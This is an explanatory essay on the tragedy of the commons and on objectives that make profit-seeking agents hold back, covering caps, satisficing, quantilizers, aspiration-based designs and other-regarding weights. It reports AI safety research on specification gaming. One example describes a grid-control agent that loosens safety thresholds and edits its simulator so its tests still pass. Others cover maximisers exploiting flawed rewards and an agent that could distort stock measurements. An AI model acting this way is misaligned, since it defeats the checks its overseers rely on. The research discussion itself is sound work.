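# Restraint in profit-maximising agents: how self-limiting rules fare against greed

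## Why greedy agents overuse what they share

A shared resource is one that several agents can draw on, where each unit one agent takes lowers what the others get. Examples include fishing grounds, pastures, groundwater and the capacity of a network link, and the agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. When each agent takes whatever earns it the most, together they tend to take too much, and all of them can end up poorer than if they had taken less. Economists and ecologists call this the tragedy of the commons. One possible remedy is an agent designed to hold back, through a cap on what it takes, a target it treats as good enough, or some concern for the others. How well such an agent does depends heavily on who else is drawing on the resource.

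### Where the argument comes from

William Forster Lloyd described the problem in lectures at Oxford in 1833, using pastures left open to many herds. The modern economic version comes from fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", rent being the surplus left after paying the costs of catching the fish. While any surplus remains, another boat has reason to join, so boats keep joining until the surplus is gone.

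The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous with his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He acknowledged Lloyd, though Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that he did not mention Gordon. Hardin concluded that "freedom in the commons brings ruin to all". Anthropologists and political scientists objected that most real village commons are not free in this sense. Dasgupta (2005), in *Common Property Resources*, recounts the dispute and calls grazing land "a most unfortunate example" for Hardin to have chosen, since local pastures usually have known users and rules about access. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities write and enforce such rules, and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for that work. CORE Econ's *Social interactions*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes Valencia, where farmers have rationed irrigation water by custom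 for centuries. A water court there settles disputes, and almost everyone follows its rulings although no law compels them to.

Hardin (1998) later wrote, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". Even for an unmanaged commons, ruin is probably too strong a prediction. Dasgupta notes that an open resource can survive if taking from it costs enough relative to what it is worth, and gives the example of tropical rainforests before the chainsaw. This leaves the narrower claim that agents under no common rule will overuse what they share, and a very small game is enough to show why.

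### The harvest game

Two agents draw on one resource. Agent i takes an amount x_i, and X is the total that the agents take between them. Agent i then earns

x_i(12 − X)

The bracket is the value of each unit to the agent who takes it. It starts at 12 and drops by one for every unit anyone takes, so the resource yields nothing when the total reaches 12. *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides from George Mason University, uses the same game for users who share bandwidth, with a capacity of 1 instead of 12.

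An agent's payoff is what it earns, and its objective is the quantity or rule by which it chooses. Self-limiting designs are possible because the two can differ. A greedy agent's objective is its own payoff, so at each decision it chooses whatever maximises that payoff.

Suppose the other agent, j, takes x_j. Agent i's payoff is then x_i(12 − x_j − x_i). If i takes slightly more, each extra unit brings in its current worth, 12 − x_j − x_i, but it also knocks one off the value of every unit i already has, which costs x_i. The gain and the cost balance where 12 − x_j − 2x_i = 0, so i's payoff is highest at

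x_i = (12 − x_j)/2

This is i's best reply, the action that maximises its payoff given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best reply to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Here both agents must satisfy x = (12 − x)/2, which gives x = 4. They take 8 units in total, each unit is worth 4, and each agent earns 16.

The two agents could do better. A single owner of the resource would choose X to maximise X(12 − X), which peaks at X = 6 with a payoff of 36. If the two agents split that take evenly, each takes 3 and earns 18. This is the joint optimum, the actions that maximise the sum of their payoffs.

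So both agents would prefer 3 each to 4 each. But the best reply to a rival that takes 3 is to take 4.5, which earns 20.25 and leaves the rival with 13.5. The greedy agent gains 2.25 and ignores the 4.5 its rival loses. Even if the agents could choose only between 3 and 4, each would earn more by taking 4, earning 20 instead of 18 against a rival that takes 3, and 16 instead of 15 against a rival that takes 4. This restricted game is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player has one action that earns more whatever the other does, but if both choose it, both earn less than if neither had.

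If the rival also starts to maximise its own payoff, it will respond. Its best reply to 4.5 is 3.75, which raises its payoff from 13.5 to about 14.1. The first agent's best reply to 3.75 is 4.125, the rival's next reply is about 3.94, and the two converge on 4 each. Hardin described much the same process in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library. A single "nonangel" first gains at the expense of the angels, and then some of the angels, seeing that they are losing out, give up their angelic behaviour.

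Restraint here means taking less than one's best reply, so whether an agent is restrained depends on what the others take as well as on what it takes itself. For example, an agent that takes 3.75 is holding back if its rival takes 3, but is making its best reply, and so being fully greedy, if its rival takes 4.5.

The minus sign in the best reply means that if j takes one unit less, i's best reply rises by half a unit. Economists call the actions in such a game strategic substitutes. When one agent holds back, it becomes profitable for the others to take more, so greedy rivals undo part of any restraint. In other games, agents do better by matching each other. CORE Econ gives the example of choosing which side of the road to drive on, where drivers avoid collisions by doing what everyone else does. A crowded restaurant is closer to a shared resource. Diners must raise their voices to be heard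 by their companions when the next table is loud, and can lower them when it is quiet. Their voices are strategic complements, since one agent's restraint gives the others reason to hold back too. A self-limiting rule has much better prospects there than in the harvest game.

### How the loss grows with numbers

Two greedy agents waste a modest amount, earning 32 together out of a possible 36, but larger groups waste much more. If n greedy agents share the resource, each one's best reply is to take half of what the others leave of the 12. All of them are making their best reply only when each takes 12/(n + 1). A unit is then also worth 12/(n + 1), so each agent earns (12/(n + 1))². The joint optimum remains a total take of 6 and a total payoff of 36, however many agents there are.

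| Greedy agents | Each takes | Each earns | All earn together | Each could earn at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 1.4 | 0.36 |

Greedy agents overuse what they share because an extra unit lowers the value of all the units taken, and the agent that takes it bears only the loss on its own units. That is half the total loss with two equal agents and a tenth with ten. A lone owner bears all of it, which is why the first row shows no waste.

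The table fixes the number of agents, whereas Gordon's boats could join freely. In *Harvesting the Commons*, herdsmen first decide whether to pay a small fixed cost to enter, and those who enter then choose their herds. As the cost of entry shrinks towards zero, the number of entrants grows without limit and their total gain tends to zero. The same happens in the harvest game. If entry costs 1, an eleventh agent just breaks even, and the eleven together earn 11, which is what they paid to enter.

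These results also hold without the straight-line formula. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) analyses a general version in which agents choose how much costly effort to put in, and the average return to effort falls as total effort rises. Total effort increases with the number of agents and approaches the level at which the surplus disappears. In the paper's worked example of a fishery, the efficient total effort is about 0.48, while total effort under open access is about 7.5, nearly sixteen times as much. By the paper's production formula, the catch is nevertheless smaller under open access, at roughly 3.8 compared with 4.9 at the efficient level.

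In their "free lunch" result, a tax on effort in a crowded enough fishery can raise every agent's profit even if the agents never get the tax revenue back, because each gains more from the others' cutting back than it loses to the tax. This requires total revenue to fall more and more slowly as effort rises. The harvest game does not meet that condition, so a charge on each unit there would leave its agents poorer unless they got the money back. The result still shows that a limit on everyone can raise profits even when the limit itself is wasteful, but it does not extend to a limit that one agent places only on itself.

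The harvest game also assumes that overuse does no lasting harm to the resource. In *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, Gros (2022) models a resource that becomes less productive under heavy use. He finds that payoffs can then shrink as the number of agents grows, an outcome he calls "catastrophic poverty", though a limited number of "oligarchs" may remain better off. He obtains this result for a broad class of cost functions.

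### A stock that grows back

A fish left in the water today may become several by next year, so agents who share a fishery also decide how much to leave. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) introduced what is still the standard small model of this decision. Two agents fish one stock. The amount they leave, s, grows to s^α by the next period, with α between 0 and 1 and stock measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. An agent's payoff in each period is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra fish matters less to an agent that already has many. A payoff one period later counts δ times as much as a payoff now, with δ below 1.

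In *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, Amir and Nannerup (2006) compare joint and self-interested management of a fishery shared by two agents. If the agents manage it jointly, they leave a share δα of the stock in the water each period. If each acts in its own interest, they leave δα/(2 − δα), which is always less.

If α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, then δα = 0.45. Joint managers leave 45% of the stock and take 27.5% each, while separate managers leave 29% and take about 35.5% each. The stock settles at 0.45 under joint management and 0.29 under separate management. Each separate manager therefore takes a bigger share of a much smaller stock, and its long-run catch per period is about 0.103, roughly a sixth less than the 0.124 it would get under joint management.

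The difference comes from who gets the fish that an agent leaves behind. Under joint management, the managers keep the future return on a spared fish. Under separate management, the rival will take 35.5% of whatever the spared fish adds to the next stock, so sparing it is worth only 64.5% as much. The two agents end up leaving 29%, which is 64.5% of 0.45. An agent can be entirely patient and well informed about fish biology and still overfish, because its rival takes part of what it saves.

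Amir and Nannerup draw a surprising consequence from this. If each agent must commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches and can never adjust it to the state of the stock, the two selfish schedules coincide with the joint optimum, because a rival whose catches are already fixed cannot take the fish that an agent spares. In Levhari and Mirman's game, the agents can react to the current stock (though not to each other's past behaviour), and this ability hurts them. Amir and Nannerup concede that economists doubt anyone can commit to a course of action for the indefinite future. The result also holds only where agents affect each other through the stock alone. In the harvest game, agents also immediately reduce each other's returns, so committing to selfish amounts in advance would change nothing.

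Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, extend the model to two countries whose demand for fish grows at different rates. A country that expects its rival to want more fish later takes more now, before the rival can catch them. Under joint management, both countries respond to the same forecast by taking less now, to build up the stock for the larger demand.

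These results do not necessarily apply to every fishery. In *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, Hartwick (1980) studied the case where fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them, and where boats can enter and leave. He found several equilibria under both competition and cooperation, and concluded that competition does not always lead to too many boats or too few fish. Overfishing does occur in Levhari and Mirman's model, which is a good guide to the incentive to overfish, but this does not establish how many fish are left in a particular sea.

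### Better for whom

We can judge whether restraint does better than greed for the agent that holds back, for the group of agents that share the resource, or for outsiders who are affected by the game but do not play it. The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose one agent in the harvest game takes 3 while its greedy rival takes 4.5.

The restrained agent earns 13.5, less than the 16 it would have earned if both had been greedy. Some of that shortfall comes from the rival taking more in response. If the rival kept taking 4.5, giving up restraint would raise the agent's earnings only to about 14.1. The restrained agent also earns far less than the rival's 20.25, and where success decides which agents survive or get copied, that gap may matter more than how much the agent earns in absolute terms.

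Together, though, the two agents earn 33.75, compared with 32 when both are greedy, because their total take has fallen from 8 to 7.5 and each unit they take is worth more. A designer who controls one of the agents and a regulator who cares about both could therefore disagree about whether the restraint worked.

Whether outsiders benefit from a lower total depends on how the taking affects them. If the two agents are farms pumping from a river, a town downstream benefits. If they are sellers and X is the quantity they bring to market, buyers get fewer goods at a higher price. Kotchen and Salant show that this case has the same mathematical form. The joint optimum doesn't protect outsiders because it counts only the payoffs of the agents in the game.

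## Ways to write restraint into an objective

A designer who wants restraint has to decide how the agent's objective should differ from its payoff. A cap, a good-enough target or a random choice among good options leaves the agent pursuing its own payoff but is meant to stop it short of the maximum. Alternatively, the designer can change what the agent pursues by adding in other agents' payoffs, penalising it for depletion, or having it choose what would be best if everyone did the same. In the harvest game, each of these designs can bring two agents to the joint optimum of 3 units each, but they lead to very different behaviour when a rival takes some other amount or when more agents join.

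### A fixed cap

The simplest design puts a ceiling c on what the agent takes. Below the ceiling the agent is still greedy, so in the harvest game it takes

x_i = min(c, (12 − x_j)/2)

With a cap of c = 3, two agents take 3 each and earn 18. An agent can follow the rule without knowing anyone else's payoff, and anyone who can see its catch can check that it does.

But 3 is the right cap only for two agents. Three greedy agents take 3 each anyway, so the cap changes nothing for three or more agents. If agents treated the cap as a quota and filled it, four of them would make the resource worthless. The right cap for ten agents is 0.6, which is too strict for two, because they would earn 6.48 each under it but 16 each if they were greedy.

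A fixed cap can also stop working when the resource changes. If a bad year lowers the value of the first unit from 12 to 9, two greedy agents take 3 each. The cap of 3 again has no effect, even though the joint optimum is now 2.25 each. Someone therefore has to keep revising the cap, which requires knowing how many agents there are and what state the resource is in.

### A target that is good enough

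Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in 1955 that people rarely look for the best option and usually settle for one that meets some standard. He later called this satisficing. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, describe the procedure as forming an aspiration level, the payoff the agent will settle for, and halting the search once an option meets it. With an aspiration level of A, a satisficer in the harvest game accepts any x_i for which

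x_i(12 − x_j − x_i) ≥ A

Suppose the target is 15 and the rival takes 3. Any harvest from 2.21 to 6.79 then meets the target, and the greedy harvest of 4.5 is in the middle of that range. The satisficer earns 15 at either end, but the rival earns 20.4 if the satisficer takes 2.21 and only 6.6 if it takes 6.79. A satisficer that picks at random from the range takes 4.5 on average, the same as a greedy agent. Whether a satisficer is restrained therefore depends on its tie-breaking rule, and a designer who wants restraint has to add one such as "take the least that meets the target".

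Standard versions of satisficing do not include that addition. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) sets out the usual rule for an agent that learns by trial. The agent explores until some action's average reward exceeds the aspiration level, and chooses greedily from then on. Any restraint it shows comes from stopping the search early.

If no action reaches the target level, an agent following this rule picks at random. In the harvest game, a rival can easily cause this. When the rival takes x_j, the most an agent can earn is (12 − x_j)²/4, so a target of 15 is out of reach once the rival takes more than about 4.25. Against a rival that takes 4.5, the best payoff is 14.06. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports, for a related learning rule, that exploration never settles when the target is too high. Some models therefore let the target adjust with experience.

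Stirling and his co-authors think it is hard to find a good, attainable target without first working out the best option, which is the work satisficing was meant to avoid. A target that is too low sacrifices performance needlessly, and one that is too high leaves no acceptable option. When there are several agents, what satisfies one may also depend on what satisfies another.

In the harvest game, two satisficers that each take the least that earns 15 can settle at 1.78 units each. Each then earns exactly 15, which is less than each of two greedy agents would earn. If they raise the target to 18, they can settle at 3 units each, but this balance is unstable. When one takes slightly more than 3, the other has to take slightly more as well to earn 18, and both keep taking more until the target is out of reach at about 3.5.

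### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the quantilizer as a different way to avoid maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

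Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact formula. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

with an adjustment for an action that straddles the boundary. At q = 1 the agent simply copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser that can use only the actions in the base.

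A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and Taylor's main guarantee follows from this. If the objective leaves out some harm that the agent's actions cause, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth (q = 0.1) causes at most ten times as much expected harm as acting from the base distribution would. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm scores higher on the objective.

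In the harvest game, suppose the base distribution spreads harvests evenly from 0 to 9 and the rival takes 3. The best tenth of harvests runs from 4.05 to 4.95, so the quantilizer takes 4.5 on average, the same as a maximiser. Taylor's guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to matter here. The objective leaves out the rival's loss, which is 3 for each unit the agent takes, or 13.5 on average under the base distribution. The guarantee limits the expected loss to 135, but the rival would earn only 27 even with the resource to itself. Quantilization protects against strange actions that ordinary actors almost never take, which do not include overfishing.

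The result changes if the base distribution runs from 0 to 4. Each extra unit up to 4 now raises the agent's payoff, so the best half runs from 2 to 4 and the agent takes 3 on average. Two such agents earn 17.7 each, slightly less than 18 because their harvests vary. The restraint here comes from the base distribution, so an agent whose base distribution is built from the records of an overfished sea will overfish.

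MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In repeated games, the factor of 1/q applies at every step, so after ten choices from the top tenth, a particular sequence of actions can be ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

### The case for limiting a single agent

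Quantilizers and much recent work on satisficing come from research on single agents, where the concern is a mis-specified goal. The written objective only approximates what the designer wants, and a strong maximiser tends to find the cases where the two differ.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical example in which a text generator has three possible outputs. Each output's score depends 60% on how acceptable the output really is and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

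| Output | How often the generator produces it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common outputs sensibly, with A above B. But a maximiser always picks C, the worst of the three, which has an acceptability of 0.4. The generator alone averages 0.74. A quantilizer that picks from the top half (q = 50%) would choose C 4% of the time and A the rest of the time, for an average of 0.88. It does better than both because it uses the score where the score is informative and limits how often C comes up. If q is 2% or less, though, it picks C every time.

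In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a proxy, a reward that the designer builds from limited information about what is really wanted. Their benchmark is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as an untrained neural network, which achieves little but also does little harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable maximiser falls below a safety threshold unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information. Any one safe outcome is probably unattainable, so the designer has to specify a huge number of them.

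In one example, a software agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can patch any one trick after noticing it, but cannot list them all in advance.

Their remedy is to limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from the ignorant policy. They prove that however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some strength of optimisation do better than the ignorant policy, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The proof doesn't give a way to find that strength. The earlier result depends on a strong assumption, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, which they relax only in a special case. They also acknowledge that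 limiting an agent limits the good it can do.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward:

- A car's reward was how far right it moved, although its real task was to reach the finish line. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A hopping robot's reward was how far it leaned forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In a pinball game the reward was the score, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

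The quantilizers did better on the true goal than the maximisers in all three tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated human players only in the hopping task, and only when it copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. These results are decent evidence against maximising a bad goal, but rather weak evidence that quantilizing improves on copying people.

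Carey also worked out that quantilizing offers the best theoretical guarantee when the part of the goal the designer left out can make things much worse but can improve them only to a limited degree. If the possible harm has a limit and the possible benefit has none, either plain imitation or plain maximisation offers a better one.

### Objections, and the reply from aspiration-based designs

A satisficer accepts any option that meets its target, and a maximiser's choice meets every target that can be met. A satisficer may therefore use means just as extreme as a maximiser's. MIRI describes a version of this objection in which the satisficer builds a maximiser to do its work, since maximising is a very effective way to satisfice. A quantilizer limits this risk but does not remove it. If ordinary actors build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth does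 so at most one time in 100,000.

An agent with a bounded goal can also keep striving for certainty. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compares two agents that make paperclips. The first maximises a utility that stops rising at some limit. After it has built enough paperclips, it can still raise its expected utility by becoming surer that they are all there, so it counts them over and over. The second accepts any situation with an expected value of at least nine paperclips, and can stop once it is 90% sure that it has built ten.

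In the harvest game, an agent with a modest-sounding goal can take as much as a greedy one. Suppose it maximises its chance of earning at least 15 without knowing what its rival will take. Its best choice is to harvest √15, or about 3.87, whatever it believes about the rival, because that harvest reaches the target against the widest range of rival harvests. This is nearly the greedy equilibrium of 4. With a target of 18, the agent takes about 4.24, which is more than the equilibrium.

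Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators in the SatisfIA project have tried to design agents that do not maximise. *Aspiration-Based Designs 1: Informal Introduction* (2024) starts from the premise that we should not let a powerful AI system maximise any function of the state of the world. In *Aspiration-Based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* (2024), the agent tries to make the expected total of some measure equal a given value, whereas a satisficer accepts any total at or above that value. Overshooting is therefore a failure, so a maximiser's plan qualifies only if the given value is the maximum.

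Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this to acceptable ranges on several measures at once. With a single measure, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then picks a candidate action by other criteria, such as how unpredictable the environment could become after it. If the totals reachable after that action are too high, the agent chooses randomly between it and another action that errs on the low side, with probabilities that bring the expected total back into the acceptable range. It repeats this at each step with an updated range. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its goal in expectation whenever the goal is feasible.

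They also allow goals of the form "make this happen with a probability of at least 95%". An agent that reaches 95% has met the goal and need not keep counting to become more certain. They advise against maximising the extra safety criteria, since this could bring back the original problem, and suggest choosing partly at random among adequate actions.

An exact target for its own payoff would not restrain an agent in the harvest game, because against a rival that takes 3, the agent earns 15 by taking either 2.21 or 6.79. A two-part goal would restrain it by requiring it to earn at least 15 and keep the total take at or below 6. Against a rival that takes 3, the agent could then take between 2.21 and 3. Against a rival that takes 4.5, no harvest meets both conditions, so the designer has to specify in advance which one the agent should give up.

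The algorithm also assumes that the agent has a complete model of an environment with finitely many states and never returns to an earlier state. Its guarantee covers only the average result, so individual results can fall well outside the range. *Aspiration-Based Designs 1* notes that the agent might "outsource" maximisation to others, but puts a rule against such delegation beyond the project's scope for now.

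### Giving weight to the payoffs of others

A mis-specified goal is a gap between what the agent pursues and what its designer wants. A greedy agent in the harvest game may have no such gap, because it does exactly what its owner wants and the harm falls on someone else. A more direct remedy is to put that harm into the objective. Write π_i for agent i's payoff and π_j for its rival's. The agent maximises

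π_i + λπ_j

where λ is the weight on the rival's payoff. At λ = 0 the agent is greedy, and at λ = 1 it counts the rival's payoff as fully as its own. Its best choice is (12 − (1 + λ)x_j)/2, and two such agents take 12/(3 + λ) each. With λ = 1 that is 3. With λ = 0.5 they take 3.43 each and earn 17.6, so even half weight recovers about four-fifths of what greed wastes.

The agent needs to know or estimate the others' earnings in units comparable with its own. Another problem at λ = 1 is that the agent aims for a total of 6 regardless of who takes it, so one agent taking 5 and the other 1 is as much an equilibrium as each taking 3. For the same reason, the agent gives up one unit for every extra unit its rival takes, until a greedy rival has the whole resource.

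### How much of its own reward an agent may keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) produce a similar incentive with real transfers. Before the game, the agents sign a binding contract under which each keeps a share s of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, agent i ends up with

sπ_i + (1 − s)π_j

which leads to the same choices as a weight of λ = (1 − s)/s. Willis and colleagues look for the smallest transfer that makes cooperation each agent's best action whatever the others do. The share that agents may keep at that point measures how severe the dilemma is.

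Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Under the contract, a player keeps only a fraction s of the 1 it gains by defecting. If it cooperates, the other player gains 3 and passes back 3(1 − s). These amounts are equal at s = 3/4, so each player can keep up to three-quarters of its reward. Above that, defecting again earns it more.

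In the version of the harvest game where agents can take only 3 or 4, suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own payoff and receives 1 − s of its rival's. An agent that takes 4 against a rival's 3 ends up with 20s + 15(1 − s), which exceeds the 18 it would get by taking 3 when s is above 3/5. In the full game, where agents can take any amount, they reach 3 each only if they keep no more than half. Near the joint optimum, a tiny increase in one agent's harvest barely reduces the pair's total payoff, so an agent that keeps more than half gains by taking slightly more.

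Larger groups usually have to share more. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among the other players, three players can keep 3/5 of their rewards, and by the same arithmetic ten can keep only 1/4. Willis and colleagues show that how much players must share also depends on who affects whom. In another three-player version, each player's gift goes entirely to the next player in a ring. If players share their rewards equally with both others, they can again keep only 3/5. But each can keep 3/4 if it gives the remaining quarter to the player whose gift it receives.

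Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt built-in concern for others. The contract avoids this problem because agents accept the transfer expecting to profit from how it changes the others' behaviour. But the method requires payoffs that agents can transfer and value equally, and some way to enforce the promise.

### A charge for depletion

A designer can also leave the other agents' payoffs out and charge the agent for running the resource down. In the harvest game, its objective might be

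x_i(12 − X) − pX

where p is the charge for each unit of the total take. Two such agents take (12 − p)/3 each, so a charge of 3 brings them to the joint optimum. The charge exists only in the objective, so the agents keep all 36 of their joint earnings. Kotchen and Salant's tax on fishing effort, by contrast, takes real money from the agents.

The same idea works in Levhari and Mirman's fishery, where the stock grows back. Suppose each agent's objective in every period is the logarithm of its catch plus θ times the logarithm of the stock left in the water. The second term is zero when nobody fishes and falls without limit as the stock runs out. Solving the game with this objective, two self-interested agents leave a share

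(δα + θ)/(2 − δα + θ)

of the stock each period. If θ = δα, the share is exactly δα, the amount that joint managers would leave. With the earlier figures, a weight of 0.45 on the remaining stock raises the share left in the water from 29% to 45%. It compensates each agent for the part of its spared fish that it expects the rival to take.

A penalty like this depends on accurate measurement of the stock, and an agent that can influence the measurement has an incentive to distort it, just as the software agent had an incentive to loosen the grid's thresholds. A penalty on the total take also gives the agent an extra reason to stop others from fishing, by whatever means it has. Penalising only the agent's own take avoids this and leads to the same harvest.

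### Choosing what would be best if everyone did likewise

The economist John Roemer bases a theory of cooperation on the question "What would I want everyone to do?", which is associated with Immanuel Kant. In the harvest game with two identical agents, each agent chooses x to maximise x(12 − 2x), its payoff if both take x, which gives x = 3.

For agents that differ, Roemer asks whether any of them would like all the agents to scale their actions up or down by the same proportion. If none would, they are in what he calls a Kantian equilibrium. In the harvest game this is true whenever the total is 6, however unequally the agents divide it, so the test determines how much they should take together but not each agent's share.

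Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a mixture of this reasoning and ordinary self-interest in 2013. Let π(x, y) be the agent's payoff when it takes x and its rival takes y. The agent maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where κ runs from 0, which is greed, to 1, which is Roemer's rule for identical agents. They arrived at this objective by asking which preferences would survive natural selection. In the harvest game the best choice is (12 − (1 − κ)y)/(2 + 2κ), and two such agents take 12/(3 + κ) each.

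This is the same harvest as with a weight of λ on the rival's payoff, so an observer could not tell which kind of agent was harvesting from where two agents of the same kind settle. The two kinds do respond differently when a rival takes more. For each extra unit the rival takes, a greedy agent cuts back by half a unit, an agent with λ = 1 by a whole unit, and an agent with κ = 1 not at all. The agent with κ = 1 keeps taking 3 even when its rival takes 4.5. It concedes less to a rival than the agent with λ = 1 does, but it reasons as if the rival would copy it, which a greedy rival won't do.

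### From two agents to ten

The table shows how designs that bring two agents to 3 units each work with ten agents and the same settings. Each quantilizer is assumed to judge its options against the average take of the others.

| Design | Each takes, with ten agents | Each earns |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, for comparison | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Cap of 3 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Least harvest that earns 18 | No harvest reaches the target | – |
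| Quantilizer, top half of 0 to 4 | 1.09 on average | About 1 |
| Weight λ = 1 on every other agent | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Charge of 3 per unit | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| κ = 1, counting ten agents | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| κ = 1, still assuming two agents | 3 | 0 |

The cap and the quantilizer no longer have any effect, because the greedy harvest has fallen to a level they permit. The satisficer's target is now impossible to reach, because even the joint optimum gives each agent only 3.6. A weight on others' payoffs adjusts automatically, because each new agent adds another payoff to the sum, but the agent now has to estimate nine payoffs instead of one. Kantian agents do equally well if they count the others correctly, but they destroy the resource if they miscount.

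The charge of 3 is now too low, since ten agents would need a charge of 5.4. It still recovers about four-fifths of the loss from greed, and an agent can apply it without knowing the others' payoffs. A fixed penalty that is set too low works less well in the fishery. Ten agents with a weight of 0.45 on the remaining stock leave 14% of the fish each period, which is nearly twice what ten greedy agents would leave but far below the joint optimum of 45%. Reaching the optimum would take a weight nine times as large.

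## What one restrained agent gains or loses against greedy ones

When one agent holds back on a shared resource, greedy agents take part of what it leaves. In the harvest game, suppose one of n agents takes a fixed amount r and the other n − 1 are greedy. Each greedy agent's best reply is half of what all the others leave of the 12, and these replies fit together when each greedy agent takes (12 − r)/n. Together the greedy agents take

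(n − 1)(12 − r)/n

If the restrained agent leaves one more unit untaken, r falls by one and the greedy agents' combined take rises by (n − 1)/n. With two agents, the greedy one takes half of that unit. With ten, the nine greedy agents take nine-tenths of it, so the total take falls by only a tenth of a unit.

Each unit is then worth (12 − r)/n, so the restrained agent earns r(12 − r)/n. With two agents, one that sticks to 3 loses 2.5, while the pair's combined earnings rise by 1.75. If the rival had stayed at 4, the restrained agent would have earned 15, so only 1 of the 2.5 comes from taking less than its best reply. The other 1.5 comes from the rival's move from 4 to 4.5.

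In a group of ten, the same kind of sacrifice achieves much less. If one agent takes 0.6, its share of the joint optimum, and the other nine are greedy, it earns 0.68 instead of 1.19, a loss of more than 40%. The group's total income rises from 11.9 to 12.4, out of a possible 36, which recovers 2% of the income lost to greed.

Designs that bring two identical agents to 3 units each can concede very different amounts to a greedy rival:

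| Design of the first agent | It takes | Rival takes | It earns | Rival earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Cap of 3, or κ = 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 | 33.75 |
| Charge of 3 per unit | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Weight λ = 1 on the rival | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The agent with the charge keeps cutting back as its rival takes more, whereas the capped agent stays at 3. If an agent gives its rival's payoff as much weight as its own, the pair reaches the joint optimum, but that agent earns nothing.

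### Why it matters that rivals can see the objective

With two agents, the formula r(12 − r)/2 peaks at r = 6. An agent that could bind itself to take 6 would push a greedy rival down to 3 and earn 18, instead of the 16 it earns when both are greedy. The gain from such aggression is larger with ten agents. The agent that takes 6 earns 3.6 instead of 1.19, while each of the other nine earns 0.36.

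But the agent must actually be bound. Its best reply to a rival that takes 3 is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25, and a rival that foresees the switch has no reason to settle for 3. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in 1960 and pointed out that a decision rule can serve as a commitment. An agent that predictably follows a rule, even when another action would earn it more, can change what its rivals do.

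An agent's objective can lead it to follow a fixed rule. Suppose an agent maximises its lead over its rival, π_i − π_j, which puts a weight of λ = −1 on the rival's profit. In the harvest game this lead is (x_i − x_j)(12 − x_i − x_j), and it is largest at x_i = 6 whatever the rival takes. A greedy rival that knows this can do no better than take 3. The agent then has no reason to switch to 4.5, the most profitable reply to 3, because its lead would shrink from 9 to 6.75.

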